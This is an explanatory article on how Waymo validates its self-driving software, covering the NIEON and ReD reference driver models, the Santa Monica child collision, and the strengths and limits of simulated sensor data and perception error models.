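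The most important number in such a model is the response time. Some regulations use a fixed one, but people react faster to some events than to others, and it is often hard to say when the event began. If a car creeps out of a driveway, there is no obvious moment at which to start the clock, a difficulty that *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) also describes. Johan Engström and other Waymo researchers proposed in 2022 to start it at the first surprising evidence. In simplified form, their model is:

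response time = a + b × (T₂ − T₁)

T₁ is the moment when the evidence starts to contradict what the driver expected, and T₂ is the moment when the new situation is clear. The values of a and b come from fitting the line to recorded crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was looking at the road. For example, suppose a is 0.5 seconds and b is 0.6 (both invented). If a child runs out from behind an SUV and the danger is clear within 0.2 seconds, the response time is 0.62 seconds. If a car takes 2 seconds to creep out of its driveway, the response time is 1.7 seconds.

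For NIEON, a person marks T₁ and T₂, following written rules for each kind of scenario. The model then uses a single response time, although the response times of real attentive drivers vary.

Once the model driver responds, its braking increases at 30 m/s² per second until it reaches 8.3 m/s², which takes just under 0.3 seconds. The simulation runs braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and keeps the best valid result. A real driver must choose without knowing how each would turn out, so in this respect the model is better than a human.

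Scanlon and colleagues applied NIEON to the 16 Chandler cases in which the Waymo car had to brake hard or swerve. The Waymo car prevented 12 of the collisions and NIEON prevented 10. They estimate that the Waymo car removed 93% of the serious injury risk in the original crashes and NIEON removed 84%. They report that the Waymo car had the lower risk in every case, although there was no risk left to compare when both avoided the collision. A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily disappear with a slightly different response time or reconstruction. The study shows that an attentive driver would have prevented most of these crashes, so NIEON is a much harder standard than the original drivers.

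### Collision Avoidance Testing

Waymo also uses NIEON to decide whether new software is ready for the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes this programme as it stood when Waymo was preparing to operate without drivers in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The library for these cities had over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

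The scenarios came from police crash databases, studies that film ordinary drivers, dashcam recordings, Waymo's own driving and its engineers' knowledge of the planned service area. Waymo added more scenarios for new cities. It counted eight to nine times as many pedestrians in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix as in Chandler, and more double-parked vehicles, so it added scenarios such as a person breaking away from a crowd or jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

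To check the library, Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which another road user had made the first surprising move. In each case, a safety driver had taken over during a road test, and a simulation showed that the vehicle would otherwise have collided. The library had no matching scenario for 106 of them, about a quarter, and Waymo added new ones. This suggests that the library was still missing conflicts after years of collecting.

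#### The pass rule

Waymo divides the scenarios into 35 safety groups by type of conflict. In each group, the Waymo car must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON. The same rule applies to the vehicle scenarios as a whole and to the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios as a whole.

A serious-injury event is a collision in which the estimated risk of serious injury exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 10% for an adult pedestrian but 1.5% for a child, partly because the front of a car strikes more of a child's body. Waymo also reduces a in the equation above for scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which shortens NIEON's response time and makes these scenarios harder for the car to pass. The paper does not give the reduced values.

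The 13,000 scenarios fall into 35 groups, so the average group has about 370. Within a group, the car could hit pedestrians in 30 scenarios that NIEON handles safely and still pass, if it avoided collisions in 30 others where NIEON failed. Kusano and colleagues argue that demanding a better result in every scenario is impractical, partly because NIEON chooses the best swerve in hindsight. Their argument is reasonable, but engineers would still want to examine each of those 30 failures, especially if most involve the same kind of pedestrian.

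Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the results cannot provide a crash rate. It avoids filling the library with conflicts that NIEON always escapes or never escapes, because those conflicts would not separate good software from bad. As a result, a fault that makes the car fail in an easy situation is more likely to show up in other tests.

The software for San Francisco and Phoenix passed. The paper does not report the number of collisions in each group, so outsiders cannot tell by how much it passed.

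#### Recorded and simulated sensor data

Collision Avoidance Testing uses more real sensor data than the Chandler study. Most scenarios at the time began as recordings from a closed track, some of them staged at Castle. Engineers could then change another road user's position or speed in the recording to make the conflict more urgent. They fully simulated the sensor data for scenes that were too dangerous or impractical to stage, and the share of such scenes was growing. All the final tests run in simulation, with the car's perception, prediction and planning software. Engineers delay each part of the software by its 95th-percentile running time on the road to allow for slow computing.

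This is a better test of learned perception than an object list, but it does not cover variations in appearance. Kusano and colleagues say that testing every appearance of every object might require hundreds or thousands of times as many scenarios. They rely on separate perception tests to show that the car performs equally well across those variations. If those tests missed a problem with reflective clothing, for example, Collision Avoidance Testing would probably miss it too.

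Before each launch of driverless service, Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with pedestrian and cyclist mannequins. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, and in most runs the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. The first condition compares only totals, so the simulation could meet it and still miss individual failures of the real car.

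### The Reference Driver

In June 2026, Waymo announced a newer model called ReD, for Reference Driver. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*, describes the research behind it. Waymo and Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands collaborated on the work.

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as ways to reduce free energy, a quantity that sets an upper limit on surprise. A driver model based on this theory includes beliefs about what other road users will do and preferences about outcomes, such as making progress without a collision. The model updates the beliefs as new evidence arrives, then compares possible manoeuvres by how well their expected results match the preferences and how much they would reduce uncertainty.

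A simplified version of the published model, with invented numbers, shows how this produces a response time. The model driver passes a parked SUV and estimates a 1% chance that somebody is about to run out. A shape then appears at the bumper. This is 50 times as likely if someone is running out as if nobody is, so by Bayes' rule the chance rises to about 34%. A second piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to about 96%. The driver brakes when braking looks better than carrying on, so the response time depends on how quickly the evidence arrives.

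Waymo (2026) describes two main differences between ReD and NIEON. ReD chooses between braking, swerving and a combination of the two as the conflict develops, and it needs no human annotation, so engineers could run it on thousands of scenarios. Waymo also says that ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids entering the conflict. NIEON cannot do this, which became important after a collision in Santa Monica.

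### The Santa Monica collision

Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby when a Waymo car struck the child in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*. The child stood up after the impact and walked to the sidewalk, and the fire department evaluated and released her.

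In a statement quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), Waymo said that its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The quoted statement does not name the model, but it was probably NIEON, since the paper on ReD came out five months later.

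A short calculation shows how much earlier the Waymo car would have had to brake to produce this difference. It is only an illustration, because it assumes that both drivers brake at a constant 7 m/s² and that Waymo's car hit the child at exactly 6 mph. The distance a car needs to slow from speed v₀ to speed v₁ while braking at b is:

d = (v₀² − v₁²) / 2b

In metres per second, 17 mph is 7.60, 14 mph is 6.26 and 6 mph is 2.68.

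- Waymo car: (7.60² − 2.68²) / 14 = 3.6 metres of braking
- Attentive human: (7.60² − 6.26²) / 14 = 1.3 metres of braking

The Waymo car therefore started to brake 2.3 metres earlier, a distance a car covers in 0.3 seconds at 7.60 metres per second. If both drivers brake at NIEON's maximum of 8.3 m/s², the difference is about 0.25 seconds.

A computer could plausibly respond that much sooner than an attentive person, so Waymo's figure is believable. It is also sensitive to small errors in when the human is assumed to brake. In the same calculation, braking 0.1 seconds earlier lowers the impact speed from 14 mph to about 12, and braking 0.1 seconds later raises it to nearly 16. Real attentive drivers vary by more than that, so a range would have been more informative than a single speed.

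### Whether the car should have been driving more slowly

Waymo's comparison starts with both drivers at 17 mph because NIEON copies the path and speed of the car under test and differs only in its emergency response. Scanlon and colleagues say they did this to isolate the emergency response. But a careful human might have passed a row of double-parked cars outside a school more slowly. NHTSA is asking about this part of the driving, including how the car responded to cues such as crossing guards and parked vehicles, according to Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck*.

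The starting speed makes a large difference. If the child had come into view at the same distance and the Waymo car had responded and braked in the same way, it would have stopped before reaching her from any speed up to √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph, whatever constant braking we assume. With braking at 7 m/s², a human driving at 11 mph who responded 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo car would also have stopped in time. This is also an illustration, because a slower car would have met the child at a different point in her run. But it shows that a cautious human with slower reactions could have avoided the collision.

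The assumption can also make the human look better. If ordinary drivers pass that school at 25 mph, an attentive driver might have hit the child before braking. A fair comparison needs data on how fast careful drivers travel on such streets at drop-off time, and NIEON contains none.

The same problem affects software updates. Kusano and colleagues describe a new release that braked for some crossing pedestrians whom the previous release had passed closely. Simulated collisions rose, but the result relative to NIEON hardly changed, because the car's new approach also changed the point at which NIEON started to react. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it, which may well have been right. But a comparison with a driver model that always copies the car's approach could also hide a change for the worse.

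In its reply to the investigation, Waymo said it would cooperate fully and stressed the quick detection and the lower impact speed. Both points concern how well the car reacted, not how fast it should have been going. Waymo's research partly addresses the question of speed. In the Chandler simulations, the car avoided many collisions by slowing early, without emergency braking, and other parts of Waymo's safety programme deal with failures that Collision Avoidance Testing leaves out. ReD might eventually allow a direct comparison with a driver who chooses a suitable approach speed, but Waymo's announcement of the model reports no such result for a school street.

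### The federal inquiries

On January 29, 2026, NHTSA confirmed its preliminary investigation of the Santa Monica collision. The investigation also covers whether the car kept to posted speed limits and what it did after the impact. The agency appears not to have published a finding as of early November 2026.

Separate inquiries concern school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, opened one on the day of the Santa Monica collision. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. According to Blad, the violations continued after Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895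 Waymo vehicles over school buses. NHTSA uses recall queries to check whether a recall has worked.

Collision Avoidance Testing covers only conflicts that other road users start. A car that drives past a stopped school bus starts the conflict itself, so even a perfect test result would be little evidence that a car stops for school buses.

### Outside checks of the driver models

Outsiders have so far checked only parts of Waymo's method. In the Chandler study, an independent firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing the purpose, so the reconstructions are unlikely to have favoured Waymo. But Waymo employees chose the inclusion rules, ran the simulations and wrote the paper. The NIEON study was also written entirely by Waymo employees. SAE, an engineering society, published *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* in April 2026, four years after Waymo's version.

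ReD has had more outside involvement. TU Delft's record of the paper lists seven authors, three from the university and four from Waymo. Waymo's announcement quotes strong praise from Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who created active inference. His endorsement is credible support for the theory, but it does not test whether the model brakes when real drivers do.

No group without ties to Waymo appears to have published a replication of the Chandler comparison or of the 14 mph estimate. Outsiders cannot run Waymo's driving software or its simulator, so they would struggle to repeat the full method. They can test the driver model separately, since Waymo has released the research code for ReD under a non-commercial licence. For example, researchers could put volunteers in a driving simulator, have a simulated child run out from behind a parked SUV, and compare the volunteers' braking with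 the model's predictions. They could also record how fast the volunteers drive past the SUV before any child appears. To check the Santa Monica estimate, they would need Waymo to publish the car's speed in the seconds before the collision and when the child came into view.

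## How sensor data are simulated, and how perception networks respond

Unlike a reference driver model, which is given the positions and speeds of other road users, the driving software has to find those road users in camera images and lidar points. In a wholly simulated test, another program has to generate both. It must produce a new image for each camera at least ten times a second, from the simulated car's current position. Developers can calculate the sensor data from a virtual 3D world, use a neural network to make calculated images more realistic, rebuild a recorded drive in 3D, or have a generative model produce the whole scene. They can also skip simulating sensor data and instead add typical perception errors to a list of the objects in the scene.

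### Rendering and lidar ray casting

In physics-based rendering, artists or programs build the street, the SUV and the child out of small triangles and give each surface a material, such as painted metal or wool. The renderer adds the sun and other lights, then works out how much light reaches each pixel of the virtual camera. A sensor model adds camera effects such as lens distortion, exposure and noise.

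Simulated scenes typically have surfaces that are too clean, simplified reflections and too little variety. If the simulator's library contains 12 child models, every simulated child who runs into the road is one of those 12. Simulations of less common sensors also lack realism. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) tested the CARLA simulator's version of an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full images. Detectors trained only on its output did poorly on real recordings.

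Lidar simulation can use the same 3D world. For each laser pulse, the program calculates where the sensor was and which way it pointed, follows a straight line to the first surface and records a point there. This is called ray casting. A real pulse may not come back, because the receiver registers a return only if it is strong enough. The received power is:

P = P₀D²ησ / (4πR⁴β²)

P₀ is the power sent out, D the diameter of the receiver's opening, η the share of power left after losses in the air and the sensor, R the distance and β the angular width of the beam. The target's cross-section, σ, depends on the size, reflectivity and angle of the patch the beam lights up. If the whole beam falls on a child's coat, the lit patch grows with R², so doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter. A coat that reflects a tenth as much light returns a tenth of the power. The simulator therefore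 needs the coat's infrared reflectivity, which can't be determined from its visible colour.

*LiDARsim* (Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a lidar simulator from Uber's self-driving unit and the University of Toronto. It uses scans of real streets and more than 25,000 scanned objects instead of artists' models. The researchers found that real scans had about 10% fewer points than ray-cast ones. After ray casting, a neural network estimates the chance that each pulse returns, based on its distance, its angle to the surface and the brightness in earlier scans. The simulator then drops points at random according to those chances.

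A pulse can also produce more than one point. Part of the beam may hit the edge of the SUV while the rest travels on to the child behind it, and some lidars record both echoes. A ray caster that stops at the first surface records only the SUV. A spinning lidar also takes about a tenth of a second to complete a scan, during which a car at motorway speed moves 3 metres and a child running at 2.5 m/s moves 25 centimetres. A simulator that freezes the scene during each scan therefore puts moving objects in slightly wrong places.

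### Translating rendered images into realistic ones

Image translation changes the appearance of a simulated image but keeps its layout. Recent systems mostly use diffusion models, which learn by removing noise added to real images. To make a new image, the model starts from noise and removes it in steps, while additional networks guide each step towards the simulated scene.

Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, trained such a translator on matched pairs of real and rendered images. To make the pairs, they recreated recorded drives from two urban districts in South Korea in a digital twin, a detailed 3D copy of the same streets. They replaced each recorded vehicle with the most similar model in the simulator's library, estimated where the sensors had been, and rendered a copy of each real image. The translator learned to produce the real image from the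 rendering, a depth map, and a map of which pixels belong to the road, buildings and vehicles.

The main risk is that the translator changes what is in the picture, for example by turning a patch of rendered sky into trees, which researchers call semantic flipping. The simulator might record a child at a spot where the translator has painted a bush. If the detector then reports no child, the test counts this as a miss by the detector, although it is an error the translator caused. The translator can also create false confidence by drawing a barely visible child more clearly than a real camera would record her.

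Limiting how much the translator changes the image reduces this risk but leaves more of the simulator's artificial look. Lim and colleagues compared several ways of feeding the rendered image to the translator. One closely preserved the road and its geometry, but the output still looked simulated. Another produced more realistic images but lost thin details such as lane markings, which a lane-keeping system depends on.

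### Reconstructing recorded drives

Developers can also rebuild a street from recordings of it. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a colour and a density. Gaussian splatting uses a large number of soft, coloured blobs instead. To draw a pixel, both methods follow the line of sight away from the camera and blend what lies along it:

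C = Σ cᵢαᵢ(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

C is the colour of the pixel, and cᵢ and αᵢ are the colour and opacity of the i-th blob or sample point, counting from the camera. The factors in brackets give the share of light that gets past everything in front of that blob or point. A program compares the drawn images with the recorded ones and adjusts the blobs or the network until the images match.

*Instant NuRec* (2026) replaces this adjustment with a trained network that outputs the blobs directly. On the 140 scenes in its evaluation, this took about 1.5 seconds per scene instead of 75 minutes. The images are slightly worse, but a 3D detector scored about as well on them as on images from the slower reconstructions.

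Matching the recorded images leaves much of the scene undetermined. In a single image, a small blob 8 metres away looks the same as one twice as large 16 metres away. Images from other positions can reveal the difference, but when a car drives straight ahead, its camera positions vary little from side to side. If the simulated car swerves 2 metres to the left, blobs at the wrong depth shift by the wrong amount, and the edge of the SUV may smear. Surfaces that no camera recorded, such as the pavement behind the SUV, are missing or guessed.

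Reconstructions are therefore more reliable when the car only brakes, because it stays on the recorded path. In a dart-out, however, the child starts behind the SUV, where the cameras recorded little, and testers usually have to insert the child themselves. People are also harder to reconstruct than vehicles because their shape changes as they move. LiDARsim completes a half-scanned car by mirroring it along its length, but this doesn't work for a running child. Manivasagam and colleagues left pedestrians and cyclists to future work.

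One way to measure how much rendered images degrade away from the recorded path is to use a second camera. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) reconstructs scenes from the front camera alone and renders them from the position of the front-left camera. That camera also recorded real images, so the researchers can compare a detector's output on the real and rendered versions. Their method repairs the rendered images with a diffusion model, and they report a smaller gap between the two outputs than with the other methods they tried. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turns a recorded drive into a CARLA scenario and renders the camera images with Gaussian splatting, which lets the driving software take its own path through the scene.

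### Generative world models

A generative world model uses recent sensor data and the car's actions to predict what the sensors would record next. Developers train it on many recorded clips, adjusting it to produce the rest of each clip from its start. In a closed-loop test, the model generates new images after each command from the driving software.

Unlike a conventional simulator, such a model may have no separate list of objects that fixes their positions. A child who passes behind a parked car can reappear taller or in a different coat, or not reappear at all. Each new image builds on earlier generated ones, so small errors can accumulate. The tester also needs to check where the model drew the child, because it may not have followed the requested layout exactly.

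#### The Waymo World Model

Waymo (2026) announced its World Model on February 6. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Google DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data for its own sensors as well as camera images. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported that Waymo expects the model to help it expand to more markets.

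Engineers can control the model in three ways:

- Driving actions: they can take a recorded drive and generate what the sensors would have recorded if the car had braked later or taken another route.
- Scene layout: they can change the road, the traffic lights, and the positions and behaviour of other road users. This would be the natural way to add a child behind an SUV.
- Language: they can ask for another time of day or other weather, or describe an entirely new scene.

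The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into simulated camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. Waymo says the model stays realistic when the simulated car leaves the recorded route, whereas Gaussian splatting breaks down. It also says quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations, and it has built a more efficient version for these.

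The announcement demonstrates these abilities with selected videos. Waymo did not share any benchmark results or independent evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. The simulated elephant looks convincing, but outsiders cannot tell from the video whether Waymo's detector would respond to it as it would to a real elephant.

Other companies have comparable models, including Wayve's GAIA-2 and Nvidia's Cosmos family. *BodyBridge* (Azer and Flohr, 2026) notes that developers usually control driving-video models with depth maps, layouts or boxes around objects. A box describes a car fairly well, but it doesn't specify the position of a pedestrian's arms and legs or which way she is facing.

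### Why invisible differences can matter

Lambertenghi and colleagues use "realism" to mean resemblance to real observations, scenarios or behaviour. A person's judgement of whether an image looks real is a poor guide to how a network will respond to it.

Suppose a very simple detector computes its score by multiplying the brightness of each of 5,000 pixels by a small weight and adding the results. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, and each weight is either plus or minus 0.00005. The simulator draws edges slightly too soft, which happens to lower the brightness by one step wherever the weight is positive and raise it by one step wherever it is negative. These changes are too small for anyone to notice, but together they lower the score by 5,000 × 0.00005 = 0.25. That is enough to reduce the score for a child from 0.62 to 0.37, below a detection threshold of 0.50. Random noise of the same strength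 would mostly cancel out and change the score by only about 0.004.

Simulated images tend to contain consistent patterns because the same program draws every edge in the same way. A building's flat, plastic look is obvious to a person but does no harm if the detector's weights for that part of the image are close to zero. Real detectors have many layers of sums with other operations in between, so their responses are harder to predict.

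The size of the perception gap therefore depends on the network as well as the simulator. Soft edges that cause errors in one detector may not affect another that was trained on images with many levels of blur. A developer who retrains the network has to measure the gap again, even if the simulator has not changed.

### Image-similarity scores

Researchers often evaluate simulated images with automatic scores. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares two images pixel by pixel:

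PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / mean squared difference)

A higher PSNR means a closer match. Suppose a child covers 2,400 pixels of a 1920 × 1080 image, and the simulator leaves her out, changing each of those pixels by 50 brightness steps. The PSNR is 43.5. If the simulator instead draws everything correctly but makes the whole image 10 steps brighter, the PSNR is only 28.1, so the image without the child counts as a much closer match.

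Other scores avoid some of these problems. SSIM compares the local structure of two images, and LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to them. FID compares the statistics of such responses over two sets of images, and a lower FID means the two sets are more similar. FID can show that a set of street scenes looks realistic overall, but it doesn't measure whether each child is in the right place.

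The scores can also conflict. Lim and colleagues tried a simple translation method that swaps broad patterns of brightness and colour between real and simulated images. It improved PSNR from 9.1 to 10.2 but worsened FID from 101 to 118. Neither score is enough to determine which version is better for testing a detector.

### The same detector on matched scenes

A more useful check is to run one detector on real and simulated sensor data of the same scene and compare its errors. Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) did this for a camera in *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Camera-based Object Detection Algorithms*. They staged a scene on a proving ground by day, at night, in fog and in rain, reproduced it in two simulators, and ran the real and simulated videos through detection software from series production. This design measures the gap between real and simulated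 results separately for each simulator and condition, because a simulator that reproduces daylight well may still reproduce headlights in fog poorly.

#### Why average scores can mislead

Most detection studies report average precision. With a lower confidence threshold, a detector finds more real objects but also reports more false ones. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number, with 100 as a perfect score. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

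In LiDARsim, Manivasagam and colleagues trained a vehicle detector on 100,000 real lidar scans. They tested it on other real scans and on simulated copies of them, with these results:

| | Overlap of at least 0.5 | Overlap of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, real scans | 91.5 | 75.2 |
| Average precision, simulated scans | 90.2 | 77.9 |
| Vehicles with the same outcome in both | 94.7% | 86.5% |

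Under the stricter standard, the average scores differ by only 2.7 points, but the detector found 13.5% of the vehicles in only one of the two versions. Some of this disagreement probably arose because the simulator replaced each real car with a scan of a similar one. The agreement figure leaves out false detections, such as a car reported on an empty road.

#### From missed detections to different plans

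In *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (2023), Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto examined how such differences affect the planner. They rebuilt twenty 20-second recordings from a California highway, ran the same modular driving software on the real and simulated lidar data in open loop, and compared where it planned to be five seconds later.

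| Simulated lidar data | Difference in average precision | Agreement on detections | Difference in planned position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic simulator | 0.047 | 0.77 | 3.2 m |
| Without other vehicles' motion during each scan | 0.20 | 0.49 | 4.6 m |
| With extra points copied from the real scans | 0.056 | 0.83 | 2.5 m |
| With distances corrected and unreturned points removed | 0.009 | 0.93 | 0.9 m |

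In this table, average precision runs from 0 to 1, and agreement is measured by treating the detections on real data as correct. Copying in the extra points made the average precision slightly less realistic but brought the planned path closer to the real one. A developer who looked only at average precision would have rejected this change. Second and later echoes made up about 5% of the points, but adding them noticeably improved agreement.

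Simulators cannot currently match the last row, because the team produced it by replacing simulated distances with real ones and removing points that the real lidar had not recorded, which left mostly real data. This result shows that better shapes and materials would help most. The results come from a highway, where other vehicles move fast, so errors in their motion probably matter more there than on slower roads, such as outside a school.

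#### Testing translated images

Lim and colleagues took three vehicle detectors trained on real images and tested them on the real scenes, their simulated copies and the translated copies. The table shows FID and the detectors' average precision, averaged over cars, buses and trucks.

| Images | FID | FCOS3D | DETR3D | PETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | | 52.2 | 53.4 | 60.4 |
| Simulated | 101.3 | 24.8 | 30.8 | 31.1 |
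| Translated | 12.7 | 32.0 | 37.0 | 35.5 |

Translation reduced FID by almost 90% but closed only 15% to 27% of the gap in detection. Some of the remaining gap comes from the placement of the simulated vehicles rather than their appearance. Their corners were on average 0.57 metres from the correct positions, which lowers a detector's score even when it correctly finds a misplaced vehicle. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this error from that of poor image quality.

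FCOS3D trained only on the translated images reached 90% of the score it achieved after training on real images, compared with 18% when trained on the untranslated renderings. But when the same type of detector was trained on real images, it scored only 61% as well on the translated scenes as on the real ones, so the 90% is not evidence that the images are good enough for testing. Training can succeed on imperfect images if the network can learn enough about vehicles from them, but for testing, the network must make the same mistakes on translated images as on real ones. Three of the five authors also worked at MORAI, the company that develops the simulator, so an independent replication would be valuable.

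### Results for pedestrians

LiDARsim's detection tests covered only vehicles, as did those of Lim and colleagues, so neither set of tests shows how well a network detects a child running into the road. Azer and Flohr provide some evidence on pedestrians. They tested whether translated video preserves a pedestrian's pose, using simulated people in CARLA, which records their joint positions exactly.

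Azer and Flohr translated 600 clips and ran a pose-estimation network on the results. A joint counted as correct if the network's estimate was off by no more than half the distance between one shoulder and the opposite hip, which is roughly 30 centimetres on an adult. With Nvidia's Cosmos guided by a depth map, 67% of joints were correct for pedestrians within 15 metres. Adding a map that labels each body part, so the translator could distinguish left from right and front from back, raised the share to 81%.

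Many of the worst errors were flips, in which the translator turned a person around or swapped her left and right sides. A child about to run into the road can end up facing the houses in the translated image. The detector may still find her, but software that uses body direction to predict her path gets the opposite direction. The labelled body map reduced errors in facing direction by 27% compared with a map that showed only how the body's surfaces were angled.

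Azer and Flohr also varied how much real video they used to train the part that controls the body. They measured realism with KID, a metric related to FID, where lower scores are better.

| Real video in training | KID | Correct joints within 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125.6 | 80.5% |
| 66% | 99.6 | 74.2% |
| 100% | 94.0 | 68.8% |

With more real video, the pedestrians looked more realistic but followed the simulated pose less accurately, and the version with the best realism score had the worst poses. This is probably because the poses in real video were estimated by another network, while CARLA supplied exact ones.

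These results provide little evidence about distant pedestrians. Beyond 30 metres, the pose network placed only 12% of joints correctly even in the original CARLA images, so it could not be used to assess the translations. As Azer and Flohr acknowledge, the body model also represents children, loose clothing, carried objects and mobility aids poorly. They describe their method as suitable for cyclists too, but they tested only pedestrian movements. They also did not run a driving system's detector on real and simulated versions of the same person, the comparison that would come closest to showing whether a simulated child can stand in for a real one.

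### Perception error models

Simulating sensors in detail takes so much computing that it can prevent tests from running in real time, according to *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). A perception error model avoids this by adding typical perception errors to the true object list before the planner receives it.

#### How researchers fit one

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted such models to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They ran Apollo's perception module on 1,000 recorded scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore. They compared the module's object lists with the true positions, which people had marked at half-second intervals in the recordings.

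The team divided the area around the car into zones 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, and sorted objects into four groups by how much of each was visible. For every combination of zone and visibility group, they estimated seven numbers. Two are the chance that a detected object stays detected at the next step and the chance that a missed object becomes detected. The other five describe errors in distance and direction.

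The first two numbers matter because misses tend to come in runs. Suppose a detector running at ten frames a second finds a child in 80% of frames. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing her in five particular frames in a row, or half a second, would be 0.2⁵, about 1 in 3,000. If a missed child instead has only a 20% chance of being detected in the next frame, that chance rises to 0.2 × 0.8⁴, about 1 in 12.

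#### A jaywalking test

Piazzoni and colleagues used their models to test Apollo's planner in a scenario where a pedestrian walks out in front of the car. They ran the scenario 500 times for each set of sensors and counted how often the car came within a metre of the pedestrian. This happened in 99.2% of runs with errors fitted to a single front camera, and in none of the runs with lidar alone or with camera, lidar and radar together.

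The camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its estimates of her position were so inaccurate that the planner did not identify the danger. Testing detection rates alone would not have revealed this problem. Part of the inaccuracy may come from the fitting, because the researchers counted detections up to 10 metres from the true position as matches. When a slower vehicle was also ahead of the car, the car came close to the pedestrian less often, in 59% of runs, because it drove more slowly.

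By the rule of three, 500 lidar runs without a near-collision imply a rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence. But this limit applies to Apollo's planner with the fitted errors, which may differ from Apollo's real errors.

#### Errors that the model leaves out

The fitted model never adds objects that are not there, so it cannot be used to test whether the car brakes for a shadow. It also ignores an object's type and size, so a child and a bus in the same zone, with the same share visible, have the same chance of detection. The lowest visibility group runs from 0 to 40%, so the model treats a child with only a shoe visible the same as one who is more than a third visible. Ignoring type and size and using such a wide visibility group could both make the child in a dart-out too easy to detect.

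Rare errors are hard to estimate because the data contain few examples of them. If a zone has no data, the model uses the average of its neighbours. This is reasonable when errors change gradually with distance, but it would miss a blind spot behind a roof pillar. The true positions are available only twice a second, so the data cannot show how often a detector loses a child for 0.2 seconds.

Errors with a lasting cause are easier to overlook. Suppose a detector never recognises 1 child in 100, perhaps because of an unusual coat, and misses each of the others in 5% of frames at random. A model that uses only the previous frame to predict the next miss combines the two groups, giving an overall miss rate of about 6% and a 21% chance that a miss is followed by another. It puts the chance of ten misses in a row at 0.0595 × 0.21⁹, or about 1 in 20 million, when the true figure is 1 in 100. The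 model therefore leaves out almost all of the dangerous cases, even though its average miss rate is correct.

Errors can also affect several objects at once. Low sun might hide three children at a crossing, but this model simulates the detection of each child independently. More elaborate models can include glare or a lasting error for each person, provided that someone has measured these effects.

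Piazzoni and colleagues say that an error model is valid only if the car behaves the same with it as with its real perception system. Checking this for a model fitted to real data requires physical tests. Comparing the simulated and real error distributions is easier, but they call it arguably less effective. In the example of the unusual coat, a model that used the average miss rate would pass this comparison.

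### Rare cases and shared training data

Error models, translators and world models are all trained on recordings, so they may lack the same rare cases as the driving software they test. Suppose Waymo's cars have never recorded a child in a mirrored costume. Neither the detector nor a simulator trained on the same recordings would have an example of such a child, so the simulator may not render one correctly. Millions of simulated drives would then test the detector mainly on children it already detects well.

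Waymo answers that Genie 3 learned from far more than the company's fleet recordings. This is a good reply for camera images. Videos from around the world contain elephants, tornadoes and costumes that no robotaxi has encountered, and engineers can request them instead of waiting for them to appear. Even a crudely simulated elephant can reveal that a planner responds badly when a large animal blocks the road.

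The reply is weaker for lidar, because ordinary videos contain no laser returns. Waymo later trained the model to produce lidar data for its own sensors. If the fleet has never scanned an elephant, the model has to estimate how much infrared light its skin reflects by extrapolating from other objects. It may well get the overall shape right but the number of points wrong, and a detector could be sensitive to either. Broad video also has gaps for cameras. Reflective strips stopped two of the cars in the night-time braking tests from responding to a mannequin, and a model trained mostly on phone and film footage may not reproduce how such strips flare in a car's own headlights. An engineer also has to think of including the strips when requesting a simulated scene.

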